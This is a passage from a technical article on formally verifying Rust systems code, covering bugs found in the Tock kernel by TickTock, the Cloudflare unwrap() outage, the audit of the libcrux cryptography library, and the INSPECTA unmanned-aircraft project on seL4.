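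The project contains about 22,000 lines of Rust, including some 4,600 lines of supporting code and a model of the processor. The team added about 3,500 lines of annotations, roughly one for every six lines of code. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.32 lines of proof for each line of a new Rust kernel verified with Verus. Rindisbacher and colleagues put the proofs of some older kernels at 10 to 100 times the size of the kernel. But those older proofs cover functional correctness, while TickTock's cover only the separation of applications, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

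Five of the seven bugs were in the code that configures the MPU, and two were in the code that handles interrupts. The bug that did not break the separation still let an application crash the kernel.

### Application memory that overlaps the kernel's

The MPU in ARM's Cortex-M processors accepts only regions whose size is a power of two and whose start address is a multiple of that size. It divides each region into eight equal subregions, which the kernel can switch on or off separately.

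Tock gives each application one block of memory. The application's data is at the bottom, and the kernel uses the top on the application's behalf. This prevents an application from using up memory that the kernel needs for other applications. Two MPU regions cover the block, and the kernel should enable only the subregions that belong to the application.

Suppose an application asks for 3,000 bytes and the kernel needs 1,096. Tock reserves exactly the total, 4,096 bytes, because it is a power of two. Each region is then 2,048 bytes and each subregion is 256 bytes. Since 3,000 bytes don't fill a whole number of subregions, the kernel enables 12 of them, which cover 3,072 bytes. But the kernel's own memory starts at byte 3,000, so the application can read and write the first 72 bytes of it.

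Tock's developers had foreseen this and added a check. The team's slides, *Verifying Memory Isolation in Tock*, show the code and the correction, which is a single line. In condensed form:

```rust
if subregions_enabled_end > kernel_memory_break {
    memory_size_po2 *= 2;   // the missing line
    region_size *= 2;
    // then realign the start and recount the subregions
}
```

A comment above the check explained that it doubles the whole block to leave plenty of space. Without the missing line, it doubled the two regions but not the block:

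| Stage | Region size | Subregion size | Subregions on | Application can reach | Kernel memory starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 2,048 | 256 | 12 | 3,072 bytes | 3,000 |
| After the faulty check | 4,096 | 512 | 6 | 3,072 bytes | 3,000 |
| After the corrected check | 4,096 | 512 | 6 | 3,072 bytes | 7,096 |

The table assumes that the block starts at a multiple of 4,096, so the realignment doesn't move it.

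Rindisbacher and colleagues describe the bug as a problem for applications whose size isn't a power of two. In the code on their slides, however, the bug also affects an application that asks for exactly half of a 4,096-byte block. The formula for the number of subregions adds one even when the division is exact, so after the faulty check this application could reach 512 bytes of kernel memory.

Rust's types can't catch this mistake because every quantity in the calculation is a `usize`, and both 3,000 and 3,072 are valid values of that type. Ownership doesn't catch it either, because the kernel shares the 72 bytes with a separate program, and the compiler tracks references only within the code it compiles. The compiler also has no information about the MPU's size rules. The code doesn't panic because no operation overflows and no index is out of range.

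A contract can catch it, but the team couldn't write one at first. The function worked out where the application's memory ended and the kernel's began, then returned only the start and size of the whole block. A postcondition can't mention values that a function throws away. The team changed the function to return them and required that the two areas never overlap. In TickTock's final version, this requirement is part of an invariant on the data structure that records the boundaries:

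```rust
kernel_break <= memory_start + memory_size &&
memory_start <= app_break &&
app_break < kernel_break
```

Here `app_break` is the end of the application's memory and `kernel_break` is the start of the kernel's. In the example they are 3,072 and 3,000, which violates the last line. Flux rejected the function, and the team spent many hours working out why. They then used Flux to confirm that the fix worked.

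The corrected function was still hard to follow, so they redesigned the code around it. In the original, the kernel calculated the layout from the size that the application requested, while the hardware enforced a slightly different one. In TickTock, the kernel asks the MPU driver for regions that cover at least, for example, 3,000 bytes. The driver handles powers of two and subregions, then returns the regions it created. If they cover 3,072 bytes, the kernel puts its own memory after byte 3,072. The kernel can use the same code for ARM and RISC-V processors because only the drivers depend on the hardware.

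Flux also checks that each driver writes the right bits to the hardware. On the ARM chips, five bits of one register give a region's size. If they hold s, the size is 2<sup>s+1</sup> bytes, so 11 means 4,096 bytes. The team took this formula from ARM's manual and used it to define region size in Flux. A driver that wrote 12 for a 4,096-byte region would fail verification.

The redesign made verification much faster. Flux took 5 minutes 19 seconds to verify the original design, almost all of it on the allocation function. It takes 36 seconds to verify the new kernel code, and no function takes more than about 8 seconds. The interrupt code takes another two and a half minutes.

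TickTock runs about as fast as Tock:

| Operation | Tock (cycles) | TickTock (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from an application to the kernel and back | 32,640 | 32,740 |
| Allocate kernel memory for an application | 1,290 | 641 |
| Change the size of an application's memory | 1,079 | 845 |
| Load the MPU's settings | 91 | 98 |

Allocation takes half as long in TickTock because the kernel no longer recalculates the regions. In one test, TickTock left 5.6 percent of an application's memory block unused, compared with 3.1 percent for Tock. The team also ran 21 test applications on both systems. Five gave different outputs, as expected, because they print sensor readings or depend on the memory layout.

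### A missing switch to unprivileged mode

A perfect list of regions is useless if the processor ignores it. On Tock's ARM chips, one bit of a register called CONTROL decides whether ordinary code runs with full privileges. The kernel needs 0, for privileged, and applications need 1. The bit keeps its value until an instruction changes it, so the kernel has to set it before an application starts. Tock's *cortexv7m/lib.rs* (2024) does this with three assembly instructions:

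```
mov r0, #1        // put 1 in register r0
msr CONTROL, r0   // copy it to CONTROL: unprivileged
isb               // make the change take effect
```

Rindisbacher and colleagues found that the code for switching between the kernel and applications left out this step, so Tock could jump into an application while the processor was still privileged. The application could then bypass the MPU. According to *New in 2.2*, the release notes for the version that fixed the bug, applications could run code with the kernel's privileges and read or write any memory. In the vehicle, the bug would let the route planner change the speed limit directly.

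Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a well-behaved application works equally well with privileges it doesn't need. Only an application that tries to reach forbidden memory would reveal the problem.

Rust can't catch a missing instruction to set the CONTROL register because the compiler doesn't interpret assembly. A programmer who puts assembly in a Rust function has to mark the assembly unsafe and, in most cases, list the registers it changes, and the compiler relies on that list. CONTROL isn't a Rust variable, so it has no type or owner, and leaving out the instruction breaks none of the language's rules.

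Flux can't analyze assembly either, so the team built FluxArm, an emulator written in Rust for the ARM instructions that Tock uses. Its state includes the general registers, CONTROL, the stack pointers, the memory and the processor's mode. Each instruction is a Rust function with a contract based on ARM's formal description of its processors. For example, the contract for `msr` requires the special register to end up with the value of the general register.

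The team then rewrote Tock's assembly as calls to these functions and modelled a complete switch in four steps:

1. The kernel prepares the processor and starts an application.
2. The application runs. The model assumes almost nothing about what it does, so everything previously established about the registers and the application's memory is lost.
3. An interrupt occurs. The processor saves some registers on the stack, runs the right handler and restores them.
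4. The kernel resumes and finishes the switch.

Flux proves that at the end the processor is back in privileged mode, and that the kernel's stack pointer and the registers the kernel depends on have their old values. Because step 2 allows arbitrary behaviour, the proof covers hostile applications as well as faulty ones.

If the `msr` instruction is missing from step 1, CONTROL keeps the kernel's value, 0, so verification fails for a contract that requires unprivileged mode at the start of the application.

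The two values are easy to confuse. Rindisbacher and colleagues write that the model of the timer's interrupt handler selects unprivileged mode by setting CONTROL to 0 before returning to the kernel. But according to the comments in Tock's code, 0 selects privileged mode, and the team also describes the handler's postcondition as requiring privileged mode.

The proof is about a model of the assembly, so someone has to update the model when the assembly changes. The published model of the timer handler loads a fixed value into the register that controls where the processor returns. Tock's current handler instead clears a single bit of that register. The difference may be harmless, but the proof doesn't apply to the current handler until someone updates the model.

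### Subtracting one from zero

The third bug involves a system call named `brk`, which an application uses to grow or shrink its memory. The kernel calculates how many subregions to switch on and gives the MPU the number of the last one. The numbering starts at 0, so the code subtracts one:

```rust
num_enabled_subregions0 - 1
```

Without an overflow check, a count of 0 gives the largest `usize`, which is 4,294,967,295 on these 32-bit processors.

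The compiler accepts the expression because `usize` includes 0 and subtracting one from a `usize` is legal. Ownership rules don't help because a count is a plain number that Rust copies freely. A run-time check would prevent the wrong number from reaching the MPU, but only by making the kernel panic.

A refinement type can exclude the bad value in advance. Here is a simplified version of the calculation:

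```rust
#[flux_rs::sig(fn(count: usize{count > 0}) -> usize)]
fn last_subregion(count: usize) -> usize {
    count - 1
}
```

Flux would reject the function without the condition `count > 0`, because the subtraction would go below zero when `count` is 0. Adding the condition lets the function pass, but every caller must then supply a count that Flux can prove is positive.

Suppose the caller calculates the count from the start of the application's memory and the new end that the application has requested. If the application asks for its memory to end where it starts, the count is 0. The caller can't prove the condition, so Flux reports an error there. The remedy is a check before the call:

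```rust
if new_end <= start {
    return Err(InvalidRequest);
}
```

Past this point, `new_end` is greater than `start`. If the count is rounded up, it is at least 1, and the proof goes through.

In the real case, Flux likewise flagged the subtraction, and the team added a precondition about the pointers that mark the application's memory. Flux then reported that the kernel function making the call did not meet the precondition. That function had not properly checked the size the application requested. The team confirmed that a malicious application could crash the kernel by choosing values that passed its checks.

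The mistake and the warning were in different functions. Someone who saw only the first warning might have replaced the subtraction with one that stops at zero. That would have removed the overflow, but the MPU would have enabled subregion 0 for an application that should have had none. The team traced the problem to the place where the request enters the kernel by making the condition part of the contract.

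### What the TickTock proofs take on trust

The team marked 125 of the project's 2,581 functions as trusted, which means Flux uses their contracts without checking their code. More than half are in a support library, where many wrap Rust's raw pointers so that Flux can track addresses. Others print error messages or run into limitations of Flux.

Fourteen of the trusted functions state mathematical facts that SMT solvers can't prove. One is that every power of two from 8 upwards is divisible by 8. This is obvious to a person, but the code tests for powers of two with a bitwise trick, and two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, ran without finishing. The team proved these facts in the theorem prover Lean instead.

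Errors in the descriptions of the hardware would be more serious. Flux checks the drivers against 60 lines describing ARM's MPU and 78 describing the RISC-V equivalent, and it also relies on 67 functions that describe ARM's instructions. The team wrote all of these from the manufacturers' documents. If they had misread how the hardware calculates a region's size, Flux would have accepted drivers with the same error. The verification also assumes that Flux, the Rust compiler and the standard library are correct.

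For RISC-V processors, the proofs cover the memory layout and the MPU settings but not interrupts. The proofs also do not cover Tock's timers. Schuermann and colleagues report that subtle logic errors in Tock have been most common in the timers and in memory protection. A programme for a Tock developers' meeting lists separate work that verifies the timers with Verus.

### When a panic is the failure

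TickTock's theorem would still hold if the kernel stopped, because a stopped kernel gives no application access to anything. Safe Rust likewise allows panics.

For a controller, stopping can be as bad as giving a wrong output. Tock relies on its capsules not to hang or panic, but Rust doesn't prevent either. If a motor driver in safe Rust looks up `limits[gear]` with an out-of-range index, the panic stops the kernel and every application. The circuit that generates the motor's signal may keep driving the motor at the last speed it was given, with no software running to change it.

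A panic in Rust code caused a large outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many other sites (Cloudflare, 2025). Its network scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The machine-learning model that produces the score reads a file that lists its inputs, called features, and Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes. The model used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200.

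On 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that builds the file then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the limit. The software checked the limit and correctly produced an error, but the Rust code that received the result called `unwrap()`, which returns the value on success and panics on an error. Visitors to sites on the new version of Cloudflare's software saw error pages. The failures began shortly before 11:30 UTC, traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, and Cloudflare had restored everything by 17:06.

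Rust's type system had done its part. A function that can fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the programmer can't use the value without dealing with the possibility of an error. Calling `unwrap()` is a legal way to do that. These simplified lines show it next to an alternative:

```rust
// panics if the new file is too large
let features = load(&new_file).unwrap();

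// keeps the old features instead
let features = match load(&new_file) {
    Ok(f) => f,
    Err(_) => last_good_features,
};
```

A verifier that proves the absence of panics gives `unwrap()` the precondition that the result holds a value. In this case the precondition depends on a file from outside the program, so nothing in the program could have established it. The proof would have failed, as it did for Tock's subtraction, and an engineer would have had to write code to handle the error.

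But a proof that the software never panics would not have determined what that code should do. It could have returned an error page for every request, which involves no panic and would have caused much the same outage. The code could also have behaved like Cloudflare's older software, which some customers still used. That software didn't crash on the oversized file, but it gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors.

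According to Cloudflare (2026), the company has since chosen a third response, in which the software rejects a file it can't read and continues with the previous one. If there is no previous file, it lets traffic through without the feature. To verify this, an engineer would need a contract that specifies what the software does after a bad file as well as after a good one.

The company also banned `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers check new code for violations. The rule would have caught the line that failed in November, but it covers less than a proof that the code cannot panic, because a bad array index or a division by zero can also cause a panic.

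Neither the rule nor a proof about the Rust code would have corrected the database query or slowed the spread of the bad file, which reached Cloudflare's whole network almost at once. Cloudflare called gradual rollouts of such changes the most important part of its plan. A second outage, in December 2025, came from code written in Lua, not Rust, that also assumed its input was valid.

Cloudflare's solution of keeping the last good value isn't safe for every value in a vehicle. It makes sense for a speed limit of 100 when the new limits file is damaged. But if a vehicle kept its last speed command after losing contact with its planner, it would keep driving at that speed, which could be disastrous. A delivery robot could stop instead, but an aircraft in flight could not. Someone has to choose a safe response for each machine and put it in the contract before a verifier can check it.

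## Errors found in the formally verified Rust library libcrux

In 2026 an outside auditor reported thirteen vulnerabilities in the cryptographic library libcrux and a companion library. An older product page from Cryspen, the French company that developed libcrux, called it "safe to use and free of bugs." Libcrux comes with proofs, unlike the Tock code that contained the seven bugs.

An autonomous vehicle needs cryptographic code like libcrux to encrypt its messages and to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. Hardin tried his Rust subset on a large part of a cryptography library, but only as a prototype. The messaging service Signal and projects at Google already depend on libcrux, according to Red Sky Alliance's summary of the audit, *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*. Among deployed code, libcrux is the most direct test of the idea of verifying a subset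 of Rust.

The two libcrux algorithms that matter most here are ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs data so that others can check who sent it. Both are American standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

### From Rust to F*

Cryspen wrote both algorithms directly in Rust and verifies them with hax, a tool it developed with Aarhus University. *hax*, by Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues, describes the tool's three stages. A front end plugs into the Rust compiler and takes the program after type checking. An engine then rewrites the program in a series of small steps. Finally, a back end prints the result in the language of a prover such as F*, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. F* passes what it can to an SMT solver, and a person supplies any lemmas the solver needs.

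hax forbids less than Restricted Algorithmic Rust does. It accepts the earlier `apply` function and rewrites the call `apply(&mut s, &l)` as roughly `s = apply(s, l)`. hax also moves early returns to the ends of branches, which a programmer using Hardin's subset has to do by hand. It doesn't accept raw pointers or user-written functions that return mutable references.

Here is a condensed version of a function from ML-KEM, with its contract:

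```rust
#[hax::requires(-BARRETT_R <= value && value <= BARRETT_R)]
#[hax::ensures(|result|
    -FIELD_MODULUS < result && result < FIELD_MODULUS &&
    result % FIELD_MODULUS == value % FIELD_MODULUS)]
fn barrett_reduce(value: i32) -> i32 {
    let t = i64::from(value) * BARRETT_MULTIPLIER + (BARRETT_R >> 1);
    let quotient = t >> BARRETT_SHIFT;
    value - (quotient as i32) * FIELD_MODULUS
}
```

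ML-KEM does its arithmetic modulo 3,329, so it can replace any number with a smaller one that differs from it by a multiple of 3,329. This function finds a small replacement. Given 10,000, it subtracts 3 × 3,329 and returns 13. It multiplies and shifts instead of dividing because the time a division takes can reveal a secret input.

hax translates every addition, subtraction and multiplication into an F* operation that requires a proof that the result fits its type. F* finds these proofs without help for inputs from −2,147,468,667 to 2,147,468,667. At the next number up, the last multiplication overflows. The contract allows only inputs up to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, in either direction. To prove the contract's last line, about remainders, a programmer had to add one lemma about multiples.

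### Bugs in code without proofs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities were in code that no proof covered. Nadim Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code.

One of the nine errors caused decryption failures in Signal. Signal's new protocol sends ML-KEM messages in pieces because they are large. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that the protocol relies on an incremental interface that creates a ciphertext in two steps. Signal's *spqr-syft* (2025) stores the unfinished state as a plain list of bytes between the steps.

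A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, and either byte can come first. A motor speed of 100, for instance, consists of the bytes 0 and 100, and a program that reads them in the opposite order gets 25,600. libcrux has separate versions of ML-KEM for different kinds of processor, and these versions treated byte order inconsistently. Users on several operating systems could not decrypt some messages until a fix arrived.

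The companion library, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to the holder of a public key. Each message needs a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key, and hpke-rs derived its nonces from a 32-bit counter. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) points out that the code's test for whether the counter had run out compared it with a value that no 32-bit number can reach. In a release build, the counter would wrap from 4,294,967,295 to 0 and the nonces would repeat.

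The ciphers involved combine each message m with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages share a nonce, they share k, and it cancels out:

$$c_1\oplus c_2=(m_1\oplus k)\oplus(m_2\oplus k)=m_1\oplus m_2$$

An eavesdropper who can guess one message can then read the other. A vehicle that sent a thousand messages a second under one key would reach this point after 50 days. hax could have prevented the bug. If someone had run the counter code through it, F* would have required a proof that adding one never overflows, and no such proof exists.

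An ML-DSA signature includes a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066 because someone had doubled a constant. The signature format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) warns that a device could accept firmware that every other verifier would reject. This would require a malicious signer, so the bug alone would probably not let a stranger forge a vehicle's update.

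A nearby check in the same code tested a count from the previous row of data instead of the current one. The programmers had rewritten the loop containing this check because early returns triggered a bug in Eurydice, a tool that translates Rust into C. Symbolic Software thinks the rewrite made the mistake harder to see, though the original loop may have contained it too. Advocates of language subsets rarely mention that code written to suit a tool can be harder for people to read.

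GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa*, a page of security advisories, confirms both ML-DSA bugs. Cryspen fixed them on 4 March 2026.

One of the nine errors is the same mistake that caused Cloudflare's outage. A decryption function correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code that called it used `unwrap()`, so one bad message could crash the program. A line that would have handled the error had been commented out.

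### Errors in the specifications

The other four errors were in specifications and proofs. One concerned rounding. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by storing each number from 0 to 3,328 in only d bits, and the receiver converts the short number y back to an approximation of the original:

$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y)=\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor$$

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number instead of always down. The F* specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, in both the compression and decompression formulas. That constant is correct only for compression, which divides by 3,329.

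| Bits (d) | Short number (y) | F* specification | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The Rust code used the correct formula, so nobody received a wrong result. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification had been wrong since its first version in August 2024, and claims that the two formulas disagree on every input at each of the five sizes that ML-KEM compresses to. This is an overstatement for 11 bits, where the formulas differ on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and both turn 0 into 0.

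A second specification file, added in the same change, left a step out of encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials into another form to multiply them quickly and must convert the product back before adding it to anything else. The specification omitted the conversion back in one place, but the Rust code was again correct.

An error in the ML-DSA proofs is harder to assess. The fast version of ML-DSA uses AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that operate on several numbers at once. F* can't examine a processor, so someone has to describe in F* what the instructions do. The description of multiplication took two numbers, x and y, and returned x times x instead of x times y.

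F* didn't detect the error because a setting hid this definition from the solver. The solver instead used about five axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. One is that multiplying by zero gives zero. For x = 3 and y = 0, this axiom gives 0, but the hidden definition gives 9.

Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Kobeissi calls the proofs built on these axioms unsound. The practical damage may be smaller, because the axioms are true of the multiplication that the processor performs. A proof that uses only the axioms, and never the hidden definition, can still be right about the processor. But someone would have to read each proof to check whether it uses the definition, and a prover should make that unnecessary.

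### Proofs that the build skipped

An attempt to complete the proofs for the ML-KEM code would have failed, because the code was correct and did not match the wrong formulas. A programmer would have had to find out why, and would probably have discovered the wrong constant. Symbolic Software argues, however, that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched those formulas.

F* never checked the relevant proofs, so none of them failed. The build files for libcrux list modules that F* should "admit", which means accepting their claims without proof. The list included the module that connects ML-KEM's encryption code to its specification, but the project's status table marked that module as verified for correctness.

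The remaining error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. A programmer seems to have copied it from the one-bit case, in a change titled "remove admit". F* would have rejected the lemma, but by default the build skips the proofs of modules it classes as slow, including this one. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated check that turned those proofs on. The status table marked this module as verified too, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

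For ML-DSA, the build listed 27 modules for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding. That list did not include key generation or the top-level code for signing and checking signatures, so even a full run of the proofs would not have examined the doubled constant.

### The developers' reply

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied a week after the first findings and before Symbolic Software published the specification errors. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) claims that "many" of the core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA are verified, and only for run-time safety and functional correctness. Other parts of libcrux come from HACL*, an older library written and verified in F*, and the Rust code around them is unverified. Users must trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries, including the functions that provide special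 processor instructions. Bhargavan also offers no proof that the compiled code is safe from timing attacks, and describes libcrux as a young library still in pre-release.

For context on bugs like these, the reply describes HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of F*. Most of the bugs found in its nine years of use were in a small amount of C code that connects the library to each platform, and two were specification errors.

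Bhargavan concedes two of the reported bugs. One was in fallback code for an instruction that some ARM processors lack. This bug corrupted hashes, and GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) lists wrong shared keys and invalid signatures among the results. Bhargavan had written that code and tested it on ARM machines that have the instruction, so the tests never ran the fallback. The other bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Bhargavan does not discuss hpke-rs in the reply. Bhargavan writes, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

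That sentence remains true of the ML-KEM errors if "code" means only the Rust that users run. But Bhargavan counts the two specification errors in HACL* among that project's bugs, and by the same standard libcrux had several bugs. The reply's claim that every change to the repository requires reverifying all the code is harder to defend, because it doesn't fit the build files that Symbolic Software quotes.

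Cryspen has since toned down its advertising. Its newer product page, *libcrux*, claims to eliminate certain kinds of bugs "from large sections of its codebase." The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had criticised the old wording months before the audit, in his 2025 talk *Fast, constant-time, correct*.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how the bugs are seen. Cryspen offers paid support for libcrux and builds verification tools. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs, which it advertises as faster. The two also dispute how the fixes were handled. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed corrections and then merged the same corrections under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. In its advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), Cryspen credits Kobeissi as the first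 to report two of the bugs. Anyone can check the arithmetic and confirm that 4,095 doesn't fit in one bit, but the commercial interests and the dispute are reasons for more caution about how severe each side makes the bugs sound.

Cryspen wrote the code and replied in February, but later versions of the audit call the company CE Labs. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced CE Labs as a spin-off on 25 June 2026, the same day as the audit's latest revision.

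### The same failures at Amazon

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarises. An example from libcrux or hpke-rs fits each one:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Code for a particular processor doesn't behave as the proof's model assumes | The replacement for the missing ARM instruction |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | The call to `unwrap()` |
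| A specification omits something that real users need | Signatures that a stranger can alter into a second valid form, which causes trouble for Bitcoin |
| Code that joins verified parts uses the wrong variable or order | The ML-DSA check on the previous row's count |
| The specification or the proof is itself wrong | The decompression constant |

Kobeissi found the same types of error in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS libcrypto, but Amazon manages them differently. AWS describes its project as verifying "portions of" the library. It keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified and for which processors, and it runs the proofs automatically on every change. According to slides from AWS (2024), a run takes about 30 minutes. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody*, a paper on the project, has a section on the limits of its proofs. For example, the proofs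 cover only inputs of certain fixed sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code.

Amazon also tries to prove less than Cryspen about some of its code. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, AWS (2026) lists 384 proofs about C code, all of them about memory and type safety. Only the assembly code has proofs of functional correctness, so C code with the wrong decompression constant could pass all 384. Cryspen set itself a harder task, but Amazon has been clearer about which of its proofs are finished.

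### Four ways a verified program can be wrong

Kobeissi's types describe where in a project the failures occur. For someone deciding what to check, it helps more to ask which part of the argument for correctness has broken. There are four possibilities, and all of them could affect the verified speed limiter:

| Fault | In the speed limiter | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug outside the proof | The driver sends the two bytes of the speed in the wrong order | Tests of the whole program on every supported processor |
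| Wrong specification | The contract allows speeds up to twice the limit | Comparing the contract with the requirements and trying it on known examples |
| False assumption | The proof assumes that the stored limit is never negative, but the settings file contains −100 | Proving the assumption, or testing it against real data and hardware |
| Unfaithful translation | Integers in the prover never overflow, but those in the Rust program do | Running the same inputs through both versions, or proving the translator correct |

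Tests can provide strong evidence about the code outside a proof. One developer, bshastry (2026), compared five implementations of ML-KEM in about 181 million calls and found no disagreement. Symbolic Software (2026) built its own test suite, and libcrux passed 54 of the ML-KEM tests and failed none. But these tests don't check the F* specification, which no user runs. Ordinary tests would also miss the repeated nonce, which appears only after four billion messages.

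A proof exposes an error that is in only the code or only the specification, but not a misreading that went into both. The specification therefore needs its own tests. Testing the decompression formula on 0 would have revealed the error, since the result should be 0 but was 832 for one-bit values.

False assumptions have affected other verified systems. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes how an invalid axiom hid a bug in a verified part of the CompCert compiler. It also discusses seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that information flows only where its policy permits. Five years after that proof, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that work on the kernel's source code would not have revealed. Spectre lets information leak in a way the proof had ruled out.

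Assumptions that stand in for unfinished proofs are much easier to find, because a program can search for them. The newest version of hax can translate Rust for the prover Lean. It writes a theorem for each contract and, as Cryspen explains on the hax blog, fills in the proof with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An automated build should not mark a module as verified while any placeholder remains.

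Translation is the least examined of the four. Bhargavan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that hax translates programs correctly, and they run a program's tests in both Rust and the prover to look for differences. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports several kinds of gap between Rust programs and what hax produces from them.

Library functions add to the problem, since a prover needs a description of each one a program calls. Cryspen used to write these descriptions separately for each prover. It now writes most of them once, as simple Rust functions, and tests them against the real library on many random inputs. By late 2026 it had described parts of 35 of the 55 modules in `core`, covering about a fifth of the items in those modules.

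Even basic arithmetic can be mistranslated from Rust to F*. The contract for `barrett_reduce` requires the result and the input to have the same remainder when divided by 3,329. The function subtracts the nearest multiple of 3,329 from its input, so for 3,328 it returns −1. In Rust, `3328 % 3329` is 3,328 but `-1 % 3329` is −1, so the contract is false. F* proved it anyway, presumably because its `%` never gives a negative result, which would make both remainders 3,328. The function is correct, since −1 and 3,328 differ by exactly 3,329. Cryspen's newer version of the example uses `rem_euclid`, the Rust operation whose remainder is never negative. Running the old contract in Rust on the single input 3,328 would have revealed the error.

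## Rust components on an unmanned aircraft: the INSPECTA project

Hardin's colleagues at Collins Aerospace are now trying to extend verification from single Rust programs to the mission software of an unmanned aircraft. Their project, INSPECTA, is part of PROVERS, a programme through which DARPA, the American defence research agency, hopes to make formal methods usable by ordinary product engineers. The partners include Kansas State University, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Carnegie Mellon University, which leads work on Verus.

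INSPECTA engineers write ordinary Rust, not Restricted Algorithmic Rust, and verify it with Verus, so they are restricted only to the part of Rust that Verus can handle. The harder problem is that the aircraft runs many programs at once. A radio, a planner, a firewall and an autopilot link exchange messages on one computer, and a fault in any of them could send the aircraft the wrong way.

The programs run on seL4, a microkernel that does little more than divide memory and processor time among programs and pass messages between them. It has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports the project's first test with a Collins product. RapidEdge, the company's autonomy software for small aircraft, ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several aircraft.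 The test used a real computer and simulated flight. The team also works on a demonstration aircraft with public code, from the engineering company DornerWorks.

### The chain of proof

Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, presents the project's argument as a chain of proofs from the system's design down to its machine code. By September 2026, the links stood roughly as follows:

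| Link | What it should establish | State |
|---|---|---|
| System model | The components' contracts fit together | Automatic proof for each model |
| Code generator | The Rust contracts mean the same as the model's | Manual inspection; proof planned |
| Rust components | The code meets its contracts | Proved for two firewalls, not for the network driver |
| Kernel configuration | Programs get only the access that the design gives them | Main translation step proved in 2024 |
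| Kernel | seL4 keeps programs apart | Proved for several processors; timing in progress |
| Kernel interface | Proofs about programs can build on seL4's proofs | In progress |
| Rust compiler | The machine code does what the Rust code does | No proof |

The model at the top is in SysML v2, a standard language in which systems engineers describe components and the connections between them.

### An output below 18 and an input below 20

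Nobody could verify a whole aircraft's software in one piece, so the team gives each component a contract and reasons about the contracts. A component's assumptions are preconditions on its inputs, and its guarantees are postconditions on its outputs. Hardin's slides show two components in a row:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| First | Input below 10 | Output below 18 |
| Second | Input below 20 | Output below 38 |

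The first component's output y is the second one's input. If x is the input to the pair and z is its output, the argument is:

$$x<10\ \Rightarrow\ y<18\ \Rightarrow\ y<20\ \Rightarrow\ z<38$$

Only the middle step concerns the connection between the components, and it is simple arithmetic. An engineer could rewrite the first component so that its output sometimes reached 19, and the second component would need no new proof. But the method loses some precision. For example, the second component might never output more than 34 when its input is below 18, but its contract doesn't include that, so the argument can establish only a limit of 38.

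A model checker called AGREE carries out this reasoning. It checks that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components downstream, and that together these guarantees imply those of the whole system (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*). For contracts that describe behaviour over time, AGREE uses k-induction. It shows that a property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever the property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next step.

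AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that tests and code reviews of those components are not exhaustive, and that an error in one component can invalidate the result for the whole system.

The contracts can also contradict each other. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a simulated NASA aircraft with four redundant flight computers. One component set the gain, the factor by which a computer's signals to the control surfaces are multiplied, and its 17 requirements included these two:

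```
ccdl_failed => (fcc_gain' = 1)
osas_failed => (fcc_gain' = 0)
```

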